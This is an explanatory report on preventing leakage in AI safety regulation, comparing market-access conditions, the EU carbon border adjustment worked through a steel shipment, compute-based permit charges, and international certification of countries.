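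If only 10% of customers abroad would switch to an unsafe rival, the same developers would lose 4 sales abroad to keep 10 at home. They would choose the safe version everywhere, provided a second version cost more than those 4 sales were worth. The developer that ignores the home market would end up with 16 sales, all of the unsafe version. So the outcome depends on how much foreign customers dislike the safe version, the size of the home market, and the cost of a second version. In this case the developers comply only if fewer than 25% of customers abroad would switch. If they sold 20 at home instead of 10, the limit would be 50%.

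The EU's estimated 15–22% of the world AI market is smaller than the 30% in the example. But a country that imports AI has an advantage over one that makes it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) argues that a country that taxes its own leading developer's AI profits may push the developer's activity offshore, while an importing country is better able to tax a developer that relocates. This is presumably because the customers stay where they are when the developer moves. The same should hold for a safety condition on sales.

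Making a second version is expensive when the rule affects training, but it can also be difficult when the developer can't tell its customers apart. In 2026, American restrictions on two Anthropic models applied only to foreign nationals. But as Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* explains, Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. A rule based on users' location would have been far easier to confine to some users.

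Splitting customers between versions costs an AI developer fairly little. Lancieri and colleagues point out that a social network loses much of its value if Europeans and Americans can't reach each other on it, but a chatbot works just as well if its other users are on a different version. They add that AI still needs great scale to be efficient. Most of the expense is therefore in building the model twice.

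The government also has to detect sales. If it can't detect any of foreign developers' sales, only home developers obey the condition and the total rises from 58 to 76. If half of the 18 foreign sales in the home market go undetected, the total is 67. Lancieri and colleagues point out that smugglers can hide drugs much more easily than cars, and that digital services can be even harder to stop. Governments have struggled for years to block foreign gambling sites. But Airbnb has to show where its rental homes are, so regulators can search for illegal listings automatically. Like Airbnb, a large AI developer has to advertise to find customers. Regulators who find the product still have to work out whether it is safe.

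The remaining 58 sales matter little to the home country if the harm stays near the user, as with biased hiring software. If the models help criminals attack computers, any of those sales could lead to attacks on the home country. The condition then protects the home country mainly by changing what developers sell elsewhere, which is what its government controls least.

### Harm from training

Harm from training, such as the copying in the Getty case, is the same whether the developer later sells 50 copies or 58. The threat of losing a market prevents this harm only if the developer changes its training to keep access, or if training would be unprofitable without that market.

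In an older example, Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence, and then showed extracts to readers in Europe. Lancieri and colleagues describe this as arbitrage over where to develop a product. European regulators could see the service, but the copying that might have broken European law had happened in the United States.

The AI Act tries to deal with this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Lancieri and colleagues think it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU, so developers may still have a reason to train elsewhere. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the same concern about taxes, because mobile firms may change where they train and run their models unless countries coordinate.

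A government can stop some leakage by making safe or lawful training a condition of sale. A developer then gains nothing by moving training abroad, as long as it wants to sell in that market and an inspector can find out how it trained the model. Neither the condition nor the inspection applies to a developer that trains a model only for its own use, or only for customers in lenient countries.

### Why exempting exports lets the harm out

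Countries with a value-added tax usually charge it on imports and refund it on exports. Goods in each market then bear the same tax, wherever they come from. A full border adjustment for carbon would likewise charge importers for emissions and refund exporters, so that exporters don't lose foreign customers to producers who pay no carbon price. The government can base the refund on an industry's average emissions, so that an exporter still saves money by polluting less than average.

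The equivalent for AI is to exempt exports from the safety rule. In the example, home developers would then keep all 20 of their sales abroad, and foreign developers would have 50. Leakage would be zero because no customers would have switched developers. But 70 unsafe sales would remain, compared with 58 when the rule also covers exports, because the exemption cuts $R$ from 50 to 30, which outweighs the fall in $L$. A government that judged the two policies by leakage alone would choose the exemption, even though it is the worse policy.

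A market-access condition on its own has this exemption because it covers only what developers sell in the home market. To get from 70 to 58, the country needs a separate rule for its exporters.

Whether that rule is worth the lost exports depends again on what foreign customers do. With the rule, 12 of the 20 exports become safe and 8 go to foreign rivals. If all 20 went to rivals, home developers would lose their export business and the world would be no safer than with an exemption. If the rivals' models were also more dangerous than the exports they replaced, the rule would make the world less safe.

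A closer equivalent of the tax refund would be for the government to keep the requirement and pay exporters the cost of meeting it. If the payment won back the 8 lost sales, all 20 exports would be safe and only 50 unsafe sales would remain. But the government would need to know what the safety work cost, and trade law restricts export subsidies.

### When the rule binds only the importer or deployer

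The example treats each model as the work of one company. In practice, a hospital may buy a note-summarising tool from a local software firm that built it on a foreign developer's general-purpose model. The local firm is much easier to regulate, so a government may apply the whole access condition to it.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, show how this can reduce safety. Their game has two players: a developer, which they call the generalist, and a company that adapts the model to a particular field, which they call the domain specialist and which is roughly a deployer. It runs as follows:

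1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer, both or neither.
2. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety and in performance.
3. The deployer can add to either but can't reduce what the developer has done.
4. The two companies share the revenue from the finished product. If either refuses to take part, both get nothing.

The 2025 preprint by Laufer and colleagues includes a simpler version with safety alone. The players' payoffs are

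$$U_G = \delta r\beta_1 - c_0\beta_0^2 \qquad U_D = (1-\delta)r\beta_1 - c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the safety of the developer's model and $\beta_1$ is the safety of the finished product. Each unit of safety brings in revenue $r$, and the developer gets a share $\delta$ of it. Each company's cost is a coefficient ($c_0$ or $c_1$) times the square of its own contribution to safety, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

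Suppose $r$, $c_0$ and $c_1$ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation each contributes 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50 and each company earns 0.1875. Now the regulator requires the deployer to reach 0.49, slightly less than the product already achieves. The developer then contributes nothing, because the deployer has to make up the full 0.49 itself. The deployer accepts this because it still earns about 0.005. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, and the developer's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.245.

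That fall is tiny, but with these numbers any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, and a minimum just above 0.375 reduces its safety by about a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer prefers to go on as before. If it is above 0.50, it exceeds the level of safety the market provided, so the product has to become safer.

A larger example in the preprint has one developer and three deployers in different fields. Setting a minimum safety level of 1.2 for the deployers alone lowers safety in two of the three fields. Every product has to meet the minimum, so those two fields must have been above 1.2 before. A single threshold can therefore be weak for one industry and demanding for another. When the regulator also requires 0.8 from the developer, safety doesn't fall in any field, and it rises in the least safe one.

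Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum for the deployer backfires if costs are quadratic, as they are here, and if both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. A minimum for the developer alone never backfires, and well-chosen minimums for both can raise both companies' payoffs. In the simple version, requiring 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product doubles safety and raises each company's payoff from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both companies gain because each wanted to invest more but couldn't trust the other to do its part.

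The proof shows that a harmful minimum exists, but not that governments are likely to choose it. In 49,686 simulated games, Laufer and colleagues found that only a narrow range of rules backfired, with modest effects on safety, while a wider range benefited both companies.

The risk looks more serious when two countries use the same model. Laufer and colleagues leave competing regulators to future research, but their formulas can illustrate the case. Suppose a foreign developer supplies one deployer in the home country and one abroad, with the same costs, revenue and equal split as before.

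| Home country's rule | Safety of the developer's model | Safety of the product at home | Safety of the product abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Deployer must reach 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Deployer must reach 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Deployer must reach 0.9, developer 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Without a rule, the developer earns more from both deployers when it makes its model safer. Once the home deployer has to reach a fixed safety level, extra work no longer raises the developer's revenue there, so the developer halves its effort. A minimum of 0.7 for the home deployer makes both products less safe. A minimum of 0.9 succeeds at home, but safety abroad falls by a third, and the home regulator would have no reason to notice. This is leakage even though no developer has moved and no customer has switched. If the home country also binds the developer, safety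 abroad returns to its old level, as long as the developer doesn't make a separate model for each country.

Competition among developers could weaken the effect. Laufer and colleagues suggest that deployers who face a safety requirement would look for developers that had already done much of the safety work. Their game has only one developer, so the deployer can't switch to another. It also treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. In the Fast Company Middle East article, Laufer writes that a medical software firm can't easily identify weaknesses it has inherited from the underlying model. Such a deployer might fail to meet the minimum however much it spent, and the developer would then have to help or lose the customer.

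The evidence from other industries is thin. Laufer and colleagues mention that Amazon has denied liability for fatal crashes involving its delivery contractors, arguing that the contractors are responsible. This shows a large company using contractors to limit its liability, but not that a safety rule for contractors made Amazon spend less on safety. Their comparison with early internet law is even looser. In the 1990s, an American court held the online service Prodigy liable for users' posts because it moderated them, while CompuServe, which didn't moderate, escaped liability. Those rulings penalized a company for moderating, which is a different problem from letting a company rely on another's efforts.

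Even so, the model gives a government good reason to try to influence the developer as well as the importer. It could forbid importers and deployers to use a foreign AI model unless the developer itself has passed safety tests. The legal duty would still fall on a company within the country's jurisdiction, but the developer could no longer leave the safety work to its customers. A developer that earned little in that market might refuse the tests, and local firms would then have to build on another AI model.

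## The carbon border charge and what an AI version would have to measure

Under the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), importers of goods such as steel and cement already pay for the greenhouse gases that foreign factories emitted while making those goods. An AI version would need a substitute for each part of this scheme, starting with its unit of measurement, the tonne of carbon dioxide.

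European factories pay for their emissions through the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS), a market in which they need one allowance for every tonne they emit. The EU gives heavy industry many of its allowances free so that it doesn't move production abroad. Between 2026 and 2034, the EU is gradually replacing these free allowances with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), a charge on imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity.

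From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. They owe money for goods imported since 1 January 2026, but the EU won't sell the first certificates until 1 February 2027, as Silva (2026) reports in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*. Nobody has paid the charge yet, so the evidence about its effects comes from forecasts and from what companies did in anticipation.

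### One shipment of steel

Suppose a German company imports 1,000 tonnes of hot-rolled steel from India in the third quarter of 2026. It needs authorisation from a national authority, as does anyone who imports more than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year, and customs officers can check the authorisation electronically. The threshold exempts about 90% of importers but leaves 99% of the emissions covered, according to the European Commission's *On the application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025), a review of the reporting period. The Commission expected about 18,000 importers to remain covered, and 5,902 had applied for authorisation by the time of the review.

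The company then needs to know how much the Indian mill emitted per tonne of steel. The mill can calculate this from its fuel use and chemical processes, plus the emissions from inputs such as pig iron. For most steel products, it doesn't count emissions from electricity. EUROMETAL's *EC publishes sector-specific CBAM guidance for iron and steel* explains that the mill must also keep a monitoring plan in English and hold its records for at least six years. An accredited verifier checks the figures.

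The EU has no authority to make the mill do any of this. If the mill doesn't supply verified figures, the importer has to use a default value for that product and country. ICAP's *EU CBAM enters compliance phase and outlines path ahead* says the EU adds 10% to most default values in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, to push importers towards real data. For fertilisers it adds only 1% a year.

The importer owes one certificate per tonne of emissions, after two deductions. Combining the free-allowance formula in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) with the deduction for foreign carbon prices gives

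$$N = M\,(e - f k b) - \frac{D}{\bar{p}}$$

- $N$ is the number of certificates.
- $M$ is the weight of the goods in tonnes.
- $e$ is the emissions per tonne of goods, verified or default.
- $b$ is a benchmark based on the cleanest tenth of comparable European plants.
- $f$ is the share of free allowances still in place, which falls from 97.5% in 2026 to zero in 2034.
- $k$ is a correction that the EU applies to all free allowances, currently 1.
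- $D$ is any carbon price already paid abroad, in euros.
- $\bar{p}$ is the year's average certificate price.

The benchmark term is there because European steelmakers still get most of their allowances free, so an importer that paid for every tonne would be worse off than they are. GreenSutra's *CBAM Free Allocation Adjustment in 2026* gives the figures for this kind of Indian steel.

| Step | Per tonne of steel |
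|---|---|
| Default emissions | 4.280 t |
| With the 10% mark-up | 4.708 t |
| Free-allowance deduction (0.975 × 1 × 1.370) | −1.336 t |
| Certificates owed | 3.372 |
| Cost at €82.32 per certificate | €277.60 |

The whole shipment therefore costs the importer about €277,600, including €35,000 for the mark-up. The importer must declare the emissions and hand over the certificates by 30 September 2027. Mondaq's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism CBAM First Release of CBAM Certificate Price* puts the penalty at €100 for each tonne not covered by a certificate, so the importer wouldn't save money by paying the penalty instead.

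The table includes no foreign carbon price. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) describes the November 2026 rules, which recognise schemes in India, China, Turkey, Britain and several other countries. If Indian carbon pricing had effectively cost the mill €20 per tonne of steel, the charge would fall to about €258. A foreign scheme counts only if it covers both exports and goods sold at home, and the importer has to subtract any free allowances or rebates the mill received. An importer that uses default emissions also has to use the Commission's default carbon price for the country, whatever the mill actually paid.

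Verified data can greatly reduce the charge. In a Commission example reported by EUROMETAL, a company imports 10,000 tonnes of rails in 2027 with verified emissions of 1.567 tonnes per tonne. It owes 3,690 certificates, or about €30 per tonne of rails at the same certificate price, roughly a ninth of the charge on the Indian steel. The deduction depends on the benchmark, not on the mill's own emissions, so an importer of high-emission steel pays for all emissions above the benchmark from the first year. The EU has withdrawn only 2.5% of the free allowances so far, but the German company already pays for 72% of its declared emissions.

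### Results before anyone has paid

The clearest result so far is better reporting. According to the European Commission, the share of imports with actual emissions data rose from 8% in late 2023 to 53% in the second quarter of 2025. For consignments of more than 1,000 tonnes, it rose from 25–31% to over 90%. The Commission credits CBAM with encouraging factories to monitor emissions, which is partly fair, but the big jump came in the third quarter of 2024, when importers could no longer use default values freely. The figures also still lacked proper verification.

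Researchers disagree somewhat about how much leakage there was to prevent. *The State of Border Carbon Adjustments 2026*, from the Canadian think tank IISD (2026), concludes that leakage is significant but varies widely by sector. *Border Carbon Adjustments* (Burton, Windorf and Ye, 2026) calls the evidence mixed. Most of the studies it reviews found little leakage, but many of those date from years when carbon prices were low and industry had generous exemptions. More recent studies found significant leakage, particularly in small, open economies. The two accounts are compatible if leakage grows as carbon prices rise and exemptions shrink.

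CBAM is forecast to have a small direct effect on the climate. Rocchi, writing in the magazine *Resources*, estimates that global carbon dioxide emissions in 2040 would be less than 0.2% lower with CBAM than with the reformed ETS alone. EU imports of highly energy-intensive goods would fall by about 7%, and emissions within the EU would rise slightly as some production returned. Rocchi's model treats the charge as a tariff on each sector, so it probably misses the emissions that foreign mills would cut to pay less.

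The narrow scope also keeps the number small. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calculates that CBAM affects only about 3% of the EU's imports. Its simulations suggest that without CBAM the ETS reforms would cause significant leakage. Preventing that leakage is probably a better test of the policy than the global total, because the charge is meant to let the EU raise its own carbon price without driving industry away. Rocchi thinks the charge helped persuade European governments to give up free allowances.

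The Commission's model compares 2035 with and without CBAM. With CBAM, emissions are 11.4 million tonnes lower in the EU's neighbouring countries, 7.8 million lower in other developing and emerging economies and 0.8 million lower in the least developed countries. The effect on exporters depends on how clean their production is. Morocco's fertiliser output rises because its phosphate products need hardly any natural gas, while Algeria and Egypt, which make nitrogen fertilisers, lose output. The scenario without CBAM keeps the free allowances, so these results combine the effects of introducing CBAM and removing the allowances.

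*Beyond the Green Facade* (Jaiswal, Khaitan and colleagues, 2026) uses actual trade data to compare the value of EU imports from 68 countries in sectors covered and not covered by the charge between 2018 and 2023. Within three quarters of the July 2021 proposal, covered imports from emerging economies had risen by 42–49% relative to other goods. Jaiswal and colleagues interpret this as importers stocking up before the charge.

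That seems unlikely to be the main explanation. The charge was more than four years away, and steel is expensive to store. The study also measures euros instead of tonnes. Metal and fertiliser prices rose sharply in 2021 and 2022, and its method can't separate a price boom in the covered sectors from a response to CBAM.

A study of Indian steel exporters by Vriz and colleagues, which the European Commission cites, is more convincing because it separates clean firms from dirty ones. The cleaner firms maintained their export volumes and raised prices by 2–3%, while the most carbon-intensive firms saw their prices fall by about 9%. European buyers had apparently begun to distinguish between cleaner and dirtier firms before they owed any charge, but this doesn't show that any mill had become cleaner.

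### Clean steel for Europe, dirty steel for everyone else

A company can cut its EU charge without cutting its emissions. Suppose it has two mills that each make a million tonnes of steel a year, one emitting 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the other 3. At first it sends half of each mill's output to the EU, and making that steel emits 2.25 million tonnes. It then switches to sending all of the cleaner mill's steel to the EU and all of the dirtier mill's steel elsewhere. The emissions from making the EU's imports fall by a third, to 1.5 million tonnes, but the two mills still emit 4.5 million tonnes in total.

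CBAM prevents reshuffling within a single plant. A plant that makes the same product by both clean and dirty methods generally has to declare its average emissions. The rule doesn't extend to a company's other plants. A charge based on national averages would remove the reason to reshuffle within a country, but Burton and colleagues point out that dirty plants would then benefit from the efforts of clean ones and have less reason to improve.

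The OECD says that CBAM redirects EU imports towards cleaner countries, but some of that shift may also be reshuffling. The shift reduces emissions only if clean producers expand or dirty ones shrink. If Turkey sends its cleaner steel to Germany instead of Egypt, and Egypt buys dirtier steel from India, total emissions change little.

Using scrap is another way to avoid the charge. CBAM counts scrap metal as having no emissions, even if it is fresh offcuts from a foreign factory and making the metal caused high emissions. A mill that melts down such offcuts can report very low emissions. The Commission has proposed rules to close this gap.

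The charge can also put European makers of finished goods at a disadvantage. A European machine-maker pays more for steel whether it buys from a European mill or an importer, while a foreign rival can build the same machine with steel that carries no charge and export it to the EU. The OECD's simulations show European firms further down the supply chain losing competitiveness in this way. The Commission wants to extend the charge to about 180 steel- and aluminium-heavy products from 2028, and EUROMETAL's *CBAM price falls on-quarter, Parliament committee amends bill* reports that the European Parliament's environment committee has backed the idea. But each extension moves the problem to the next stage of manufacturing, where tracing emissions through parts from several countries is harder. Burton and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested such a charge on complex finished goods.

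CBAM gives European exporters no refund when they sell abroad. According to ICAP, the Commission has proposed a temporary fund for affected producers that invest in cleaner production, paid for with a quarter of CBAM revenues in 2028 and 2029. Industry is also pressing for more free allowances. In *EU ETS amendments*, Neder (2026) objects that the Commission's July 2026 proposals would increase them. The import charge has to match what European producers pay, so more free allowances would presumably lower it.

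### What would replace a tonne of carbon dioxide?

Carbon dioxide is unusually easy to charge for. Every tonne does the same damage and adds to the total. The emissions from making a shipment of steel also occur before it arrives, so a verifier can check the mill's fuel records. Most of the harm from an AI model comes after it enters a market and depends on what people do with it.

The obvious candidate is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ FLOP as a standard threshold for extra scrutiny and says that only a few companies can manage such training runs, each only once or twice a year. Measuring so few runs would be far less work than processing declarations from 18,000 importers.

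*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. More compute tends to make a model more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous, but neither link is close. Under a charge based only on compute, the developer of a carefully guarded model would pay as much as the developer of a poorly guarded one of the same size. If training a model to refuse dangerous requests also counted as compute, the careful developer would pay slightly more.

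Compute is also hard to assign to a product. A steelmaker adds the emissions from its pig iron to its own, and each tonne of pig iron ends up in only one batch of steel. An AI model, however, can be used in thousands of products. A developer can adapt someone else's model, or train a small model on a large one's answers, and use very little compute itself. If the state ignored the original model's compute, the developer could bring in a capable product and pay almost no charge. If the state counted all of that compute for every product, it would charge for the same training run many times.

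The same difficulty arises between countries. Each tonne of steel sold in Germany has its own emissions, while a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If every country charged for the whole training run, the developer would pay for it many times over and might abandon the smaller markets. A country could instead charge in proportion to its share of the model's sales, but the smaller that share, the less the charge would influence how the developer trains.

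Charging for use would avoid this problem. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a yearly limit on the compute that companies use to answer consumers' requests, and deliberately excludes training. That unit makes sense for the proposal's purpose, which is efficiency, but it would be odd for a safety measure, because a homework helper with millions of users would incur a far larger charge than a model that helps one person build a weapon.

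### Verifiers, prices and borders

Some of CBAM's methods would transfer quite well to AI. A state could accredit independent verifiers and let foreign developers hire them. It could also use default values with a mark-up, assuming that a model had a very large training run and no safeguards unless its developer proved otherwise. These defaults would work without any authority over the developer, though a company worried about trade secrets might prefer to pay the resulting charge rather than disclose its data. The state could begin with a reporting period, as the EU did, to find out whether developers' figures were reliable before basing charges on them.

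Checking cloud compute is feasible because cloud companies already meter and bill it. If a developer owns its data centre, a verifier has to rely on the developer's logs or get access to the machines. Safeguards are harder to check than compute in either case, because they leave no record comparable to a mill's coal bills. If testers fail to get dangerous answers out of a model, they have shown only that their own attempts failed.

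The price is a bigger obstacle, because no market sets one for an untested model. The EU and Britain can both base their carbon charges on a domestic carbon price. The EU takes its certificate price from its allowance auctions, which produced an average of €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026, according to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*. Even with a domestic price to copy, countries can arrive at quite different charges. Britain starts its own scheme in January 2027, and the indicative rates in Silva's *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (2026) would cost importers significantly less than the EU's.

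Burton and colleagues write that countries without a carbon price could fall back on estimating what regulation costs domestic producers and charging importers the same amount. They consider this the most difficult and least transparent option. In AI, the charge could equal what domestic developers spend on required tests, but paying it would still leave the foreign model untested.

The charge would also be harder to collect than one on steel. For a hosted model, the state would have to charge the developer or whoever bills the customer, and an open-weight model may have no importer to charge.

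CBAM's known weaknesses would probably be worse for AI. A steelmaker needs two mills to send clean goods to one market and dirty ones to another, while a developer can switch on a filter for one country. A charge on training compute might lead a developer to sell a smaller model in the market that imposes it and its largest model elsewhere. CBAM's gap for finished goods would also be wider. A European engineering firm would pay the charge through its AI subscription, while a rival abroad could use the same model without the charge and sell its designs in Europe, and customs officers would find the AI used in a design harder to measure than the steel in a machine.

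### A charge or a requirement when harm is rare

A charge lets a company decide whether to reduce the harm or pay for it. This is a strength for carbon, because the companies that can cut emissions cheaply do most of the cutting, and it doesn't matter which tonnes they cut.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that does €1 trillion of damage, and the state charges the developer the expected damage, €100 million a year. A safeguard that cuts the chance by 90% would cut the charge by the same share, saving the developer €90 million a year. If the safeguard costs €20 million, the developer installs it, as it would under a legal requirement (assuming the market is worth that much to it).

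The charge and a requirement have different effects when the state misjudges the developer's costs. If the safeguard actually costs €120 million a year, perhaps because it makes the product much less useful, the developer pays the charge and sells the unguarded model. Under a requirement, it would have to install the safeguard or leave the market.

Paying is the right decision in terms of expected damage, since the safeguard costs €120 million and prevents only €90 million of expected damage. But a government may reasonably regard one trillion-euro disaster as much worse than 10,000 losses of €100 million each. It would also take 10,000 years of payments to cover the damage from that disaster. The 1 in 10,000 probability is a guess, and if the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the charge is a tenth of what it should be. A requirement can rest on a bad guess too, but once a government has imposed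 it, the developer can't pay to ignore it.

The case for a charge is even weaker with several developers. Suppose ten developers have equally capable models, nine install the safeguard, and the tenth pays the charge instead. An attacker who can choose among the models will use the tenth, so most of the protection is lost. If the developers were steel mills of equal size, nine-tenths of the planned cut in emissions would still have happened. The harm from an unguarded model depends on how many other models are unguarded, so no single price per model is right.

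A charge is better suited to harms that are small, frequent and easy to count, such as a data centre's electricity use and perhaps spam. Companies and regulators can measure such harms as they happen. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, a charge also gives a developer a reason to keep improving after it has reached the minimum.

Compute still has a limited role under a requirement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues against using compute thresholds to decide directly whether a risk is acceptable. A country could use compute to choose which models to test, then use the test results to decide which ones developers may sell.

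### Christoph's compute permits

The closest thing to a countable unit that also takes account of safety comes from Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. The article, published by the World Economic Forum, proposes a permit market modelled on the ETS:

1. A regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute and signs of capability.
2. It caps the total compute available for those runs in a given period.
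3. Independent evaluations determine a risk multiplier, which is lower for developers with strong safeguards and little risk of misuse.
4. Each developer obtains permits for its compute, scaled by the multiplier.
5. Developers can trade permits. The regulator carries out random audits, with escalating penalties.

Suppose a run uses 100 units of compute and each permit costs €1 million. A developer with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 2 needs 200 permits, while one with good safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5 needs only 50. Good safeguards therefore save the developer €150 million. The multiplier fixes the worst defect of a plain compute charge, which is that developers pay the same whatever their safeguards.

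It does so by bringing back the subjectivity that compute was supposed to avoid. Christoph prefers compute because it is a physical quantity that others can verify, while judging a model's content or capabilities is subjective. But the multiplier is a judgement about capabilities and safeguards. In this example it changes the bill fourfold while the compute stays the same, so developers would have a strong reason to dispute it.

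The multiplier also loosens the cap. If every developer had a multiplier of 0.5, 1,000 permits would allow 2,000 units of compute. That is fine if those models are half as risky per unit, so the cap depends on accurate evaluations. Timing is also a problem, because a developer needs permits to train a model, but evaluators can't fully test the model until it exists. The regulator could use a provisional multiplier and settle the difference afterwards, much as CBAM importers settle the year after they import.

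Christoph acknowledges several limits: compute is not the same as harm, developers might split their training into pieces too small to count, and governments might use the monitoring to spy on private companies. Permits would therefore be used alongside other measures, including evaluations and incident reporting. Christoph still concludes that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". That may be true of carbon, but for rare disasters it depends on what the price replaces, because replacing a ban with a price could make matters worse.

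The proposal contains no border charge. A country that adopted it alone would give developers a reason to train abroad and sell the finished model back. It would then want something like CBAM, and the formula might be

$$\text{charge} = P\,s\,(mC - A) - D$$

$C$ is the training compute, including a share for any model the product builds on, and $m$ is the risk multiplier. $A$ is the number of free permits a home developer would get for a similar run, $P$ is the permit price, and $s$ is the share of the model's sales made in the country. $D$ is the amount the developer has already paid for permits abroad, scaled to the same share.

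With no free permits and a fifth of its sales in the country, the foreign developer in the example would pay €40 million with poor safeguards and €10 million with good ones. Good safeguards would save it €30 million, compared with €150 million for a home developer, so if they cost €50 million, only the home developer would gain by adopting them. If the country charged for the whole run instead, a foreign developer with poor safeguards would owe €200 million for access to a fifth of its market, and might well leave. Proportional charges would make good safeguards worthwhile for the foreign developer only if the countries adopting the charges together accounted for more than a third of its sales.

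The charge would not bring foreign training under the cap either. The EU doesn't limit how many CBAM certificates importers can buy, which is acceptable if the price per tonne is about right. But a cap on dangerous training runs is meant to hold however much developers are willing to pay. To preserve the cap, the country would have to make foreign developers buy permits from the same limited supply as domestic ones, and replace the charge with a ban on market access for any developer that couldn't get enough.

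A border charge on AI presupposes a working domestic permit market for AI, and no country appears to have one. Without one, a charge on foreign models would have no domestic cost to match, so it would be an ordinary tariff rather than a border adjustment. A tariff would be harder to defend under trade law, and Russia has already brought a trade-law challenge against CBAM itself.

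## Certifying countries instead of companies

An importing country can rarely check a foreign developer's safeguards, but the developer's own government is much better placed to do so. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) turned jurisdictional certification into a detailed proposal, in which an International AI Organization (IAIO) would assess and certify countries.

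Certifying countries could reach sales that a condition on products can't. In the earlier two-country example, a condition on every sale at home still left 58 unsafe sales abroad. If the foreign government has to pass and enforce a safety law before its exporters can sell in the home market, the law also binds developers that don't export, and all 58 sales become safe. A government may well refuse to regulate 58 sales for the sake of 10 exports, but it also has to consider the harm unsafe models might do to its own citizens, which developers mostly leave out when they calculate profit.

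### How the proposal would work

The scheme covers civilian AI only, because Trager and colleagues expect military agreements to take much longer. It has six steps:

1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up national regulators, which license developers and oversee their models.
2. A group of states founds the IAIO, which writes minimum standards with help from those regulators, companies and academics.
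3. The IAIO assesses whether each country has put the standards into law and whether its regulator can actually enforce them.
4. It certifies the countries that pass and helps the others fix their shortcomings.
5. Participating states ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
6. If they wish, they also stop exporting AI chips and models to those countries.

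The IAIO can't punish anyone, so all enforcement falls to participating states, which act through their own trade laws. An appendix to the proposal argues that world trade law allows this.

The import ban extends to products built on models from uncertified countries. Suppose a Canadian hospital wants a scheduling program from a Danish company, and both countries have certificates. If the company built the program on a model from an uncertified country, Canada has to refuse it. This stops developers in uncertified countries from reaching certified markets through another certified country, provided that someone can trace which model the program uses.

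Small countries may not be able to afford a regulator that understands frontier models, so the IAIO would inspect companies directly for any state that asked. The state would handle the penalties. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which discusses the same kind of organisation, adds that future rules might restrict poorly governed countries' access to powerful AI. In that case, helping a country regulate AI would also help it get the technology.

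Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the scheme could begin with a few major players, who would agree on minimum standards and use access to their markets to attract others. It is less clear who would run the organisation. Trager and colleagues consider a UN agency, an independent non-profit and a public-private partnership, and suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries. They worry that powerful states would quarrel over policy or use the monitoring to learn about their rivals' companies.

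### Making enforcement the default

When a large AI exporter stops enforcing its safety law, each importing country has a reason to keep buying its products and leave it to others to ban them. To solve this, Trager and colleagues propose that a country must have a law banning AI products from uncertified countries to keep its own certificate. Once the IAIO withdraws the exporter's certificate, these bans apply without any further decision, and a country that keeps buying risks losing its own certificate. Importers would therefore have to act together to avoid enforcing the ban.

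Trager and colleagues note that this has worked in parts of maritime regulation. They also cite a 2022 study that found that international treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

They warn, however, that the departure of a key market could set off a chain of exits. Suppose five certified countries, A to E, make up the world AI market, and A leaves. The others must now ban A's models or lose their own certificates. Suppose also that giving up A's models would cost each of them as much as losing access to 40% of the world market.

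| Country | Share of world market | Other members' share after A leaves | Other members' share after B leaves too |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 25% | 35% | – |
| C | 15% | 45% | 20% |
| D | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| E | 10% | 50% | 25% |

B is the first to follow A out, because access to the remaining members is worth less to it than A's models. C, D and E would have stayed if B had, but now they leave too. If A's models had been worth only 30%, all four would have stayed. No one would have followed either if E had been the first to leave, instead of A, and its models were easy to replace.

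The condition therefore works well against small countries and badly against a country whose models everyone wants. This is a serious weakness because the United States and China make nearly all the leading models. Without the condition, B could keep buying from A and still sell to C, D and E. The agreement would survive, but A would lose little by leaving. Trager and colleagues accept that the stronger version needs more political will to start and could decay into the weaker one or collapse.

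### The licensing thresholds of 2023

Trager and colleagues also suggested that a country might have to license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, companies that use more than a certain amount of compute for training, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who were training frontier models.

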